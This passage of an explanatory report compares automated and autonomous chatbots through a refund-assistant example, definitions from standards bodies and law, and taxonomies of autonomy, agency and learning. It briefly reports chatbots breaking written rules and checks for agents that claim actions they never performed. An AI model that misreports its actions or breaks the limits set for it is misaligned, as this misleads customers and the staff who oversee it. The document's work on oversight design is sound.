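# How autonomous chatbots differ from automated ones in oversight and learning

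## What is a chatbot, and what can people control in one?

A chatbot is a program that people converse with in text or speech. Shops, banks and health services use chatbots to answer questions and handle routine requests, and general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Claude take questions on almost any subject. Finio and Downie (2021) point out in *What is a chatbot?*, an explainer that IBM updated in July 2026, that many people take the word to mean an AI program, although chatbots existed long before the technology behind today's best-known ones.

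People call a chatbot automated when it carries out a task in place of a person, and they usually picture one that follows steps set in advance. They call it autonomous when it chooses what to do or how to do it with little human direction. Writers disagree about how to distinguish the two and about whether an autonomous chatbot must also learn. The answers depend on how chatbots produce their replies and where people can intervene.

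### Four ways to produce a reply

The oldest method is a script. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which historians usually count as the first chatbot, at MIT in the early 1960s. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, and higher-ranked keywords displace lower-ranked ones (Weizenbaum, 1966). Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns that cut the sentence into parts, and each pattern has reassembly rules, which build a reply from those parts. For example, the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then puts the third part into a stock phrase, without using the meaning of "hate", and ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a content-free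 remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum kept ELIZA's script separate from the program, so people could rewrite its rules without touching the code, even during a conversation. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got an early version of the original code running again in December 2024 and tried its teaching mode. They gave it a rule for the word "hi", typed "hi to all my friends", and got back only "your friends", because the keyword "my" outranked "hi". After they raised the rank of "hi", ELIZA applied the new rule. Its behaviour changed during use only because a person edited its rules.

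A decision tree works similarly, but usually with menus instead of keywords. Each choice leads to another menu or to a reply that someone wrote in advance.

A classifier lets people type freely instead. The designers list the intents a customer might have, such as tracking a parcel or returning an item, and attach a stored answer or a fixed procedure to each. The software picks the intent that best fits the message. In the contact-centre tasks in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026), the classifier receives one customer message and between 4 and 21 options, one of which is that no intent fits. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes how early service bots used a pipeline of separate components to understand the message, manage the dialogue and word the reply. The designers don't have to foresee every phrasing, but they still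 decide in advance everything the chatbot can do about a request.

A chatbot built on a language model can work without a list of intents or stored answers. The model, a program trained on a very large body of text, writes its reply piece by piece, each time computing which continuation is likely given the conversation so far. The chatbot can respond to almost anything, but its designers can no longer be sure that a person has read each reply before a customer does. They can regain some of that assurance through retrieval, in which the software looks up passages in an approved collection and bases the answer on them. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient-support chatbots under EU law, notes that retrieval lets a reviewer trace each response to its source documents, though the developer still has to validate the matching. According to the study, no purely generative model was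 known to have obtained classification under the EU's medical device rules, whereas one retrieval-based chatbot, Prof. Valmed, had obtained certification. Under the study's interpretation of the EU AI Act, purely rule-based chatbots do not count as AI.

The remaining kind is a language model that also makes tool calls, which are requests to other software to look something up or do something. The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then writes another call or a reply. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such systems in a simulated shop, where one tool takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method and files a return. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, such as those that update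 a record or send a message. In this report, an agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools as well as produce text.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real support chatbot that went through most of these stages. It answers questions about a bank's referral programme. It began as a dialogue tree in which classifiers and text patterns picked the branch. An intermediate version used a language model to recognise the customer's intent but kept the predetermined paths. The current version has seven tools and works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result, and either calls another or finishes by answering, asking a question, handing the customer to a person or returning them to general routing.

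In an eight-day randomised test, the new system closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the dialogue tree. Reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new system's conversations that they checked, and in 25.9% of the old one's. So giving up fixed paths need not reduce accuracy, at least for one company, one narrow subject and tools that only read records. The test compared whole systems, including a revised knowledge base, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the loop. The intermediate version contained a language model, but people had still fixed every path.

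### A refund assistant in four versions

An invented example makes the differences easier to hold on to. Suppose an online shop runs a refund assistant.

Version A follows a fixed menu. Version B is a frozen language model, meaning its internal parameters do not change while it is in use, and it only answers questions. Version C is the same frozen model with tools that look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50; staff handle larger claims. Version D adds two things to Version C: a memory store, which holds notes it can consult in later conversations, and regular retraining by the shop on its past conversations.

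| Version | What produces the reply | What it can do about a refund | What changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Menu and stored replies | Show the policy | Only what staff rewrite |
| B | Frozen language model | Explain the policy | Only what staff rewrite |
| C | Frozen language model with tool calls | Pay up to $50 | Only what staff rewrite |
| D | Language model with tool calls and a memory store | Pay up to $50 | Its notes and, through retraining, its parameters |

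A customer reports that a $38 lamp arrived cracked and that they have thrown away the box. Version A has no option for missing boxes, so the customer picks "damaged item" and reads the standard reply. Version B can discuss the missing box but cannot act on the order. Version C can find the order, apply the policy and refund the $38. Version D can do all that and also save a note about the damaged delivery, and it may handle missing boxes differently after its next retraining.

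### Where people can exert control

People can shape such a system before it meets a customer, while it is dealing with one, and afterwards.

People first set the chatbot's goal. In version A, the choice of menu options implies the goal, so nobody needs to write it down. Designers of a language-model chatbot can put it in the prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the conversation. The bank chatbot in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments, has a prompt with one block of text for its role, goals and duties, and others for conduct, the order of questioning and prohibitions. Its developers did not train the model themselves. Developers who do train a model set the goal a second time through the reward, the score that training pushes up. It is easy to choose a reward that slightly misses the goal. When Stoianov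 and colleagues rewarded answers for resembling human operators' templates, the resulting model won 74.2% of the decided comparisons on that resemblance, but in live use it closed only 78.6% of conversations without an operator, against 84.4% for the model they finally chose.

A rule can sit in the software or in the prompt, and the choice makes a large difference to control. The shop can write the $50 limit into the code of the refund tool, so that a call for $60 fails, or it can state the limit in the prompt and rely on the model to comply. The simulated businesses of Yao and colleagues have both kinds of rule. A tool returns an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile, but the airline's baggage allowances appear only in the written policy, and no check stops the model from charging for the wrong number of bags. Models do break written rules. Even after Stoianov and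 colleagues had penalised violations in training, another language model acting as judge flagged 6.3% of the chatbot's text answers for breaking one. That figure comes from 500 conversations that the old bot had failed to close, so ordinary traffic may well be easier.

People can also control versions B, C and D through training data, though this is less obvious. One possible source is past replies by human staff. When the same team checked 8,680 factual claims in such replies, the documents and records open to the chatbot fully supported only 74.8% of them. The other claims may still have been true, because staff could often see records that the chatbot could not, but a model trained to imitate them would learn to assert things it could not check. The team therefore gave the model credit in training only for reproducing claims that the team had verified. In version D, the shop must decide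 again at every retraining which claims the model should learn to reproduce.

Permissions are separate from capability, which is what a system is able to do. The model in version C may be able to write a call for a $500 refund, but the shop blocks that call. The referral chatbot has no permission to change anything. All seven of its tools are read-only, and requests that need more authority go to a person. The software around it also rejects a third identical tool call and ends any run that reaches 16 requests to the model.

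People can also control individual actions. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, shows how to mark a tool for cancelling orders as needing approval. The model can still call the tool, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call. Agno, another software maker, does the same with a refund tool in its *human approval* documentation. Approving every action takes a lot of staff time, so developers have to choose which ones need approval. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI's guide gives large refunds as an example of a high-risk decision that calls for escalation, which means handing a conversation or decision to a person.

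Finally, people can review what the chatbot has already done. The checks in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* include whether the customer's task was completed and whether the agent claimed an action that it did not perform. The second check requires the log of tool calls as well as the transcript, because "your refund is on its way" looks the same in a transcript whether or not the refund was sent. Agno recommends keeping traces of every step, typically for 30 to 120 days, and audit logs of who approved which action, for the lifetime of the product. Review comes too late to help the customer concerned unless the shop can reverse the action, but it can change what happens to later customers. Stoianov and colleagues had quality assessors read 674 of the chatbot's answers, turned the recurring errors into 14 checks, and added ten of them to the next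 reward as penalties.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe people's role while a system runs. With a person in the loop, version C prepares the $38 refund, and a clerk approves or rejects it before any money moves. With a person on the loop, version C pays at once, and the clerk monitors the refunds and can stop the assistant or reverse a payment. With people out of the loop, nobody monitors or intervenes while it runs, though the $50 limit still applies and somebody may audit the refunds at the end of the month.

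The phrases describe how people oversee the software, so the shop can run the same version C under any of these arrangements. It can also combine them, for example by letting refunds under $20 go out unwatched and sending the rest to a clerk. Version A would normally run with everybody out of the loop. A person wrote all its menu replies, but no clerk approves them before they appear on the screen.

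### The contrast that vendors draw

Marketing material tends to reduce all this to two categories, automated and autonomous. A 2022 blog post by Bot Libre, a maker of chatbot software, is reasonably representative of this usage, though not an authority on it. Bot Libre describes automated systems as working within clearly defined limits and following "predetermined heuristics", and autonomous systems as learning from changing situations and adapting to them without human involvement. It does not apply these categories consistently. It first lists its own chatbots beside cruise control as automated, then calls them a hybrid because they learn from new responses and some of their scripts change behaviour while running, and then places automated and autonomous AI on a spectrum.

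Academic writing draws a similar contrast under other names. *Error Correction and Adaptation in Conversational AI* (2024), a review article, distinguishes rule-based chatbots, which cannot learn from their interactions or improve over time, from AI-based chatbots, which have a learning component that takes in feedback and new data.

In IBM's explainer, Finio and Downie instead distinguish AI chatbots from AI agents by how much of a job the software completes. A chatbot might help a customer exchange a product one step at a time, while an agent might arrange the exchange, update the inventory and confirm the transaction with minimal input. Their distinction does not depend on whether the software learns after release. They also say that "virtual agent" has no universal definition, with some companies using it as a synonym for chatbot and others reserving it for more advanced systems, and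 that the line between chatbots, assistants and agents is becoming less distinct.

By the vendors' distinction, version A of the refund assistant is automated and version D is more or less autonomous. Version C is harder to classify. It learns nothing after release, which counts against autonomy in Bot Libre's sense, but it pays refunds without approval from the clerk or anyone else. Version D does learn, and the shop decides when to retrain it and on which conversations.

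## What separates an autonomous system from an automated one?

Version C of the refund assistant is hard to classify because people use "autonomous" for several different properties, and version C has only some of them. "Automated" has a clearer meaning. ISO/IEC's international standard for AI vocabulary, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), applies the word to any process or system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), points out that people automate activities. A carmaker automates driving, and "automated car" is shorthand for a car whose driving is automated. Likewise, the shop can automate answering questions about refunds, paying refunds, or both.

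These accounts do not specify how the machine does the work. A menu automates question answering as fully as a language model does, since no employee takes part in either case. Writers on AI have proposed at least four different things that "autonomous" might add to "automated".

### Four proposals for the difference

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings list autonomy first among the properties of an agent in their 1995 survey *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*. An autonomous agent operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its own actions and internal state. The first condition is almost the same as ISO/IEC's "automated", so only the second can distinguish the two terms, and "some control" is vague enough to include quite simple machines. For a chatbot, it makes more sense to treat the customer's messages as input than as intervention,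 and to count only intervention by the staff who direct or correct the chatbot. Customers steer every conversation by typing, so no chatbot could be autonomous if their messages counted as intervention.

In a 1997 paper, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser compared existing definitions of an agent and offered their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. The last condition excludes many ordinary programs, such as a payroll program that reads records and prints cheques, because the cheques normally don't affect what it reads next. An agent in this sense must act on an agenda but need not have chosen it. Franklin and Graesser place a thermostat at the bottom of their scale of agents, and its agenda is whatever temperature somebody set.

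Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, tie autonomy to experience. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts (what it takes in from its surroundings). They give the example of a dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The assumption that the ball is there is built into its behaviour, and the beetle can't correct it. Russell and Norvig would give an agent some initial knowledge and the ability to learn, so that its autonomy grows with experience. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, note that Russell and Norvig make adaptability a necessary condition, whereas Franklin and Graesser make it optional.

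Under ISO/IEC's definition, the most demanding of the four, a system is "autonomous" only if it is capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention ...". A system that operates under those external constraints is "heteronomous". AI Standards Hub, a British site that tracks AI standards, describes heteronomous systems as ranging from those under direct control to those under no external control. ISO/IEC also defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. So an agent could run a shop's whole refund department unaided and still not be autonomous, if it kept to the goal and domain that people gave it.

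bidt objects to this definition. If a system chooses its own goal, it is unclear how that goal relates to the reason people had for building the system. The definition also contradicts several others in which people set the goal in advance. acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous if it can reach a predetermined goal independently and in a way that suits the situation, without human control or detailed programming. The US standards agency NIST likewise has an unmanned system pursue goals that its operators assign. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes a fully autonomous vehicle as one that carries out its assigned mission within a defined scope, with no human intervention, while adapting to conditions.

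bidt seems right that ISO/IEC's definition is an outlier, and few businesses would want to buy what it describes. A shop has no use for a refund assistant that can decide to stop handling refunds. Even standards with the ISO name disagree. The vocabulary for ships from ISO (2022) calls shipboard processes autonomous when people have designed and verified them to run under automation, without human assistance, in certain conditions. By that definition a very simple process could qualify once it had passed its tests, and it would not need to choose anything.

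"Adapting" is also ambiguous in these definitions. A drone that flies around a storm adapts its route, but it may respond to the next storm in the same way. Version C adapts in this sense when it deals with a customer who has thrown away the box. Russell and Norvig also require that experience change how the agent behaves from then on.

### Definitions in policy and law

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most regulatory and standards definitions of AI models and systems derive from a few sources, mainly Russell and Norvig's textbook and a 2019 document from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. These common sources have made definitions more alike across countries, but have also spread the same ambiguities.

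Under the OECD's revised 2023 definition, AI systems vary in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD's *What is AI?* defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. It describes adaptiveness as usually relating to systems whose models can keep changing after their initial development, such as speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice.

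Because the OECD's definition uses "or", a system can be highly autonomous by acting alone even if it never learns, so version C's frozen model doesn't rule out a high degree of autonomy. Learning still counts towards both autonomy and adaptiveness, so a system that retrains itself unaided has more of both. The word "can" leaves a second uncertainty, because version C could pay refunds without a clerk even in a shop that requires the clerk's approval. It isn't clear whether the OECD would rate it by what it could do or by what the shop lets it do. The definition's reference to delegation favours the second reading, since that shop hasn't delegated the decision.

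Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act borrows most of the OECD's wording. It defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and the capability to operate without human intervention. It describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The recital also excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people, so version A probably falls outside the definition.

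In the Act, autonomy is a low threshold that nearly every AI system passes, while ISO/IEC use the same word for a threshold that almost none would pass. The two texts differ over the word's meaning rather than over a fact about machines. The legislators needed a definition broad enough to bring many products under one law, and the word "varying" leaves room for systems that act alone only a little. ISO/IEC convey the same variation by stating that AI systems operate with varying levels of *automation*.

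Other official bodies treat autonomy purely as a scale of supervision. A draft aviation vocabulary from BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy as a position on a scale of human oversight and control. According to the draft, automating more of a task can enable autonomy.

### Why the driving standard avoids the word

Carmakers argued over the difference between "autonomous" and "automated" before chatbot makers did. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, lists "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving", "robotic" and "driverless" among the terms that people use interchangeably, which causes confusion. The engineering association SAE International responded by advising against the term "autonomous" in its standard for describing driving systems.

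SAE International's *J3016* (2021) gives several reasons to avoid calling vehicles "autonomous". In robotics and AI research, the word long meant having the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People later applied it to everything the system does, which made it a synonym for "automated". This broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions such as gathering data. If it does, the standard recommends calling it cooperative. The standard also notes that some people use "autonomous" only for the highest level of driving automation, others use it for all levels, and some US state laws apply it to roughly the third level and above. In law, autonomy means self-governance, but even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

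In Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, a member of the task force behind the definitions explained that a car autonomous in the robotic sense would use no outside information, while one autonomous in the legal sense would write its own rules. The member said that nobody wants either on the road, and that people want cars that monitor their surroundings and obey traffic law.

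The standard instead describes who does what. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the version SAE published jointly with ISO, has six levels, from no driving automation (0) to full driving automation (5). The level belongs to the feature that is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. It also depends on the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

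Much of this applies to chatbots. Version C depends on the shop's order system, a payment service and often a language model that another company runs, so "cooperative" would suit it quite well. The advice to rate features also fits, because a shop might let the same chatbot send tracking links unsupervised but require approval for refunds. But SAE could define its levels around a single task, driving, whose parts are much the same for every car. Chatbots have no such shared task, and people would learn little about how a chatbot handles refunds from a level for "chatting".

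### The refund assistants under each definition

The table shows how the definitions apply to the four versions if no clerk approves or watches the payments that versions C and D make.

| Criterion | A: menu | B: answers only | C: pays up to $50 | D: C plus memory and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without direct intervention and controls its own actions (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
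| Pursues its own agenda over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Barely | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Relies on its own experience more than on built-in knowledge (Russell and Norvig) | No | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |
| Can change its own goal or domain (ISO/IEC) | No | No | No | No |
| Reaches a preset goal without detailed programming (acatech) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can learn or act without human involvement (OECD) | A little | Somewhat | Largely | Largely |
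| Has some independence from human involvement (EU AI Act) | Outside the definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, and adaptive |
| Decides self-sufficiently (SAE International's robotic sense) | Has nothing to decide | Mostly | No | No |

Version A clearly meets only one half of Wooldridge and Jennings's definition. Nobody intervenes when a customer presses "damaged item", but the menu has only one reply to give, so it controls its actions in at most a trivial sense. It barely meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, and only because that definition is broad enough to include thermostats. Each reply affects which button the customer presses next, whereas a payroll program's output has no such effect on its later input. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy*, a scale for describing how people and technology share work, puts a script with a fully known outcome at its lowest level, "manual", because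 the operator controls the outcome. ISO/IEC's vocabulary classifies the same menu as automated because no one intervenes while it runs.

The definitions conflict less over Version B. It words its own replies, so it meets acatech's condition about detailed programming, at least for the goal of answering questions. I would still hesitate to call it autonomous in ordinary speech, because it only talks and stops pursuing any agenda when the customer leaves.

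Version C gets a different answer under Russell and Norvig's criterion than under most of the others. The model's abilities come from training before release, and it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. "Hardly" seems fair, because the developers chose the training text and the reward, and the model gathered none of that text while working for the shop. But the model did derive its abilities from a large body of text, not from rules that someone typed in, so a reader who counts training as the model's own experience would put "partly" for both B and C.

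SAE's robotic sense of autonomy, self-sufficiency, is a poor measure for a chatbot whose usefulness depends on access to the shop's records. Version C fails because it needs the outside systems that let it act on an order. Version B does better because it needs fewer of them, though it can only explain the policy to a customer with a cracked lamp. Self-sufficiency is reasonable to want from a vehicle that may lose its radio signal.

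Version D relies partly on its own experience through its notes and retraining. It still fails ISO/IEC's test, because the shop controls the retraining and could undo its effects.

### Automation and autonomy as two axes

Simmler and Frischknecht argue that placing systems on a single scale from automated to autonomous conflates two questions. The first, which they call automation, is how much of a task the machine performs and how much people still do. The second, which they call technical autonomy, is how independently the machine performs its share. Their example is a program that helps a physician with diagnoses. It may suggest possible diagnoses, or it may settle on one and order medication with no human influence. In either case, it may apply fixed rules to a restricted dataset, or it may draw on outside networks and learn from past diagnoses.

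They took four of their automation levels from a 1987 study of cockpit systems by Mica Endsley and the remaining one, level 4, from the sociologist Johannes Weyer. For autonomy they found no suitable scale and built one from four yes-or-no tests:

- *Non-transparency:* can a user or observer trace how the system gets from input to output? If not, the system is non-transparent.
- *Indetermination:* does the same input always lead to the same output? If not, the system is indetermined.
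- *Adaptability:* can the system learn from its experience?
- *Openness:* can the system expand its original input, by cooperating with other systems or by gathering data flexibly?

Each level of autonomy above the first adds one of these properties to those already present.

| Level | Automation | Technical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine suggests options and a person decides | Traceable, determined, unable to learn, closed |
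| 2 | The machine acts after a person approves | Non-transparent |
| 3 | The machine acts unless a person vetoes | Also indetermined |
| 4 | The machine acts and then informs a person | Also adaptable |
| 5 | The machine acts without informing anyone | Also open |

A simple calculator is at autonomy level 1. Level 2 includes programs that weigh many factors in a way nobody can fully trace but always give the same answer for the same case. Level 3 includes programs that deliberately use chance, and programs that depend on an outside value their programmers didn't know when writing them. A system that uses machine learning is at level 4, or at level 5 if it also has access to new data from the internet.

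Where the refund assistants fall on the grid depends on which task we rate. Simmler and Frischknecht warn that any single act a machine takes over will look fully automated, so they rate a lasting function instead. A refund assistant has at least two such functions, answering questions and paying refunds, and they get different ratings.

| Version | Automation of answering | Automation of paying | Technical autonomy |
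|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Below 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | Below 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 to 5 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 to 5 | 4 |

Versions A and B answer customers without telling anyone, which is level 5, but they don't help staff decide on a payment. Version C's level depends on the clerk's role in refunds. It is at level 2 if she approves each one, level 3 if refunds go out after an hour unless she objects, level 4 if the software pays and then notifies her, and level 5 if it pays without notifying her. The scale has no level for purely human work because it was meant to classify only human–machine collaboration.

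On the other axis, version A is at level 1. Versions B and C are at level 3 because nobody can trace in detail how a language model produces its words, and because such models usually choose among likely continuations partly at random. Version C also looks up orders, but the shop fixed in advance which records it can consult, so the lookup is closer to the outside value of level 3 than to openness. Version D is at level 4 because it learns through its notes and retraining.

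The two axes can change independently. Version C can move from automation level 2 to 5 while its technical autonomy stays at 3. Versions A and B are both at automation level 5 for answering but differ by two levels in technical autonomy. The paper also illustrates this with fully self-driving cars, some of which follow wholly determined programs while others learn and exchange data with other systems.

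But the autonomy axis is an imperfect measure of independence, because two of the paper's four tests measure how hard a system is to trace or predict. According to the paper, people tend to call something autonomous when it appears untraceable. Yet something can be unpredictable without directing itself, like a coin toss. If the shop turned off the random element in version B, the same question would usually get the same answer, and B would drop to level 2 even though its relation to the staff had not changed.

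The levels also depend on the properties arriving in a fixed order. Four yes-or-no tests allow sixteen combinations, but the scale covers only five. If the shop gave version C a web search tool, version C would be non-transparent, indetermined and open, but still unable to learn, and no level fits that combination. It was perhaps unusual when the paper appeared in 2020, but it now describes many language-model agents, which search widely with frozen models. The authors acknowledge that the yes-or-no answers are a simplification and that later technology may require an extended scale. For current chatbots, it would be better to report the four answers separately than to add them up.

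The axes also affect each other. A clerk who approves a refund from a traceable program can check the rule that produced it. If a language model proposes the refund, she can check the order and the policy, but she can't retrace how the model arrived at its proposal. Her approval may therefore be a weaker check in the second case, although both are automation level 2. Learning also involves both axes. When version D retrains, a person or a program selects the conversations, and the shop can automate that job to any of the five levels. Finally, designers can often automate complicated tasks only with systems that nobody has programmed in detail, as bidt explains, so high values on the two axes will tend to occur together. How closely they go together remains an open question, because Simmler and Frischknecht derived their levels from earlier literature and illustrated them with examples, but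 did not rate a sample of real systems.

### Autonomy, agency and capability

Neither axis measures how much a system can affect. Version C at automation level 5 can pay out $50, and its two numbers would stay the same if the shop raised the limit to $5,000. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on settings such as public administration, treats this as a separate dimension called agency, defined as what a system can perceive and affect. Agency depends on the system's tools and the information it can access, while autonomy is how much the system acts without human involvement. People set both when they design the system.

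Safin and Balta's scale of autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues, describes the user's role at each level and largely overlaps with what Simmler and Frischknecht call *automation*. If the shop removes the clerk who approves version C's refunds, Safin and Balta would call the assistant more autonomous, while Simmler and Frischknecht would call it more automated, with no change in its technical autonomy. Much of the apparent disagreement about autonomous chatbots may come from using different words for the same change.

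Safin and Balta divide agency into five levels, and a system at a higher level typically has the abilities of the lower ones too:

1. The system reasons and writes from text that someone supplies, without tools.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
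5. It makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments.

Version B is at level 1 if the shop puts the whole refund policy in its prompt. The bank's referral chatbot, with its seven read-only tools, is at level 3. Versions C and D are at level 5 because they make payments. The $50 limit reduces the damage from a mistake but doesn't change the level, because the scale describes the kind of action and not its size. A shop could reduce version C's agency to level 4 by having it create pending refunds that go out the next day, even if nobody looked at them in the meantime.

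This view treats approval as a matter of autonomy and reversibility as a matter of agency. Who authorised an action doesn't affect whether someone can undo it. For example, a clerk's approval may make a mistaken refund less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover.

Capability is separate from autonomy and agency, and much of it comes from the model. Safin and Balta list model capability as a limit on what a deployment can achieve wherever it sits on their two scales. A better model might handle ambiguous claims more accurately while the shop kept the same tools and the same clerk. Versions B and C contain the same frozen model, but only C can pay anyone. Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Autonomy and agency, in Safin and Balta's sense, are properties of the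 system, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a language model is before someone has decided what to connect it to and who will watch it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as independent, but Safin and Balta reply that designers in regulated settings must consider them together. More autonomy gives people fewer chances to correct errors, so a system works reliably only if its agency stays within what the model can manage alone. Legal requirements for human involvement also restrict the choice. Four examples show the combinations. A system with little of either only summarises text that a person pastes in and moves elsewhere by hand. A "supertool" has high agency and low autonomy, as when an official triggers every change it makes to a database. An "autonomous monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings but cannot alter official records, while a supervisor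 reads the briefings and watches for exceptions. A "transformative agent" would file contracts from start to finish without anyone approving the individual steps, and Safin and Balta consider this the hardest combination to deploy.

I think the two positions are compatible. Feng and colleagues are right that a designer can build any combination, including an unsupervised system with broad powers. Safin and Balta's claim is about which combinations are wise. They support it with argument and illustrations, and their curves of equally viable designs are a sketch that assumes no formal relationship. Their argument also depends on people catching errors when they have the chance. If a clerk approves everything she sees, adding her nominally lowers the system's autonomy but doesn't make it safer to give the system more powerful tools.

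### What a wrong label costs

The harm from mislabeling a system is clearest in driving. An article in Mobility Engineering warns that people will die if consumers don't understand the levels of vehicle automation, and criticizes a *New York Times* article for calling a Level 2 system "self-driving". Level 2 is partial automation, and the driver must supervise it throughout. A driver who believes the label may stop watching, although the system still depends on the driver to take over. A clerk could make the same mistake with version C. If her manager calls it autonomous, she may assume she isn't expected to check the refunds, even though her checks are the shop's only plan for catching mistakes.

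*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what AI agents could do and what their own part was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't tell how far the agent might go in acting on it, a behaviour the researchers named "prompt gambling". Developers' definitions don't resolve this uncertainty. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes how little users will have to do. They also quote Anthropic's definition of agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". This describes who chooses the steps, and a system could meet it while asking for approval at every one.

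Calling a chatbot autonomous can also blur who is responsible, because it may suggest that the chatbot is to blame for its own mistakes. bidt argues that even if developers don't know exactly what a machine learning system has learned, whoever decided to put it on the market without an adequate case that it was dependable was negligent. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added to the system had elicited the output.

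Buyers can lose money as well. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, a company that promoted conversational AI as a replacement for human sales and service staff and also sold licences to resell it. The commission alleged that Air AI had deceived small businesses and entrepreneurs about earnings, business growth and refunds, and that some had lost as much as $250,000. The main allegations concern earnings and refund guarantees, although the complaint is sometimes cited as a case about exaggerated AI. They don't depend on the difference between automation and autonomy, so the case gives sellers no legal definition of an autonomous chatbot. If a seller promises that a chatbot can replace a sales team, a regulator can test that claim against what the product does, whether the seller calls it automated or autonomous.

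## Does an autonomous chatbot have to keep learning after release?

Under most definitions of autonomy, a chatbot can be autonomous without learning anything after release. Russell and Norvig's is the main exception. But "learning" can mean several things in a chatbot, from remembering an order number for five minutes to changing its parameters overnight. A shop would need very different controls for each.

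### Four places to store something new

A chatbot can keep new information in the current conversation, a memory store, a knowledge base that staff edit, or its model's parameters.

| Where | What triggers a change | Who checks it | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Every message and tool result | Usually nobody | Until the conversation ends or outgrows what the model can read at once | Correct it in the next message, or start again |
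| Memory store | A customer's request, a rule in the software, or the model's own call to save a note | Usually nobody beforehand, though people may read the notes later | Until somebody deletes the note or it expires | Edit or delete the note |
| Knowledge base edited by staff | An employee changes a document | The employee, and perhaps an editor | Until the next edit | Restore the earlier document |
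| Model parameters | A training run or a live update | Developers, if they test the new model before release | Until later training changes them | Go back to an earlier copy of the model |

When the customer whose lamp arrived cracked tells version C that the box is in the trash, that remark stays in the text of the conversation. The software sends this text to the model again for every reply, so the model can take the missing box into account without any change to its parameters. Version D can also save a note, which the software adds to the prompt when the same customer next writes. If staff notice many such complaints, they can add a paragraph about missing boxes to the policy page, and the chatbot will apply it to every customer from then on. Retraining could make the model more likely to give the same answers without looking up a page.

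A mistake is much harder to remove from a chatbot's parameters than from other places where it stores what it learns, such as notes. Staff can find and delete a false note, but a trained model has no single entry to delete because training spreads the effect of each example over many parameters. A shop that reinstalls last month's copy of the model also loses everything useful the model has learned since.

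A chatbot's behavior can change over time even if its model's parameters are frozen. For example, if version D saves the note "this customer never has to send photos", it may handle that customer's next claim differently.

### Retraining and live updating

A careful shop might retrain version D as follows:

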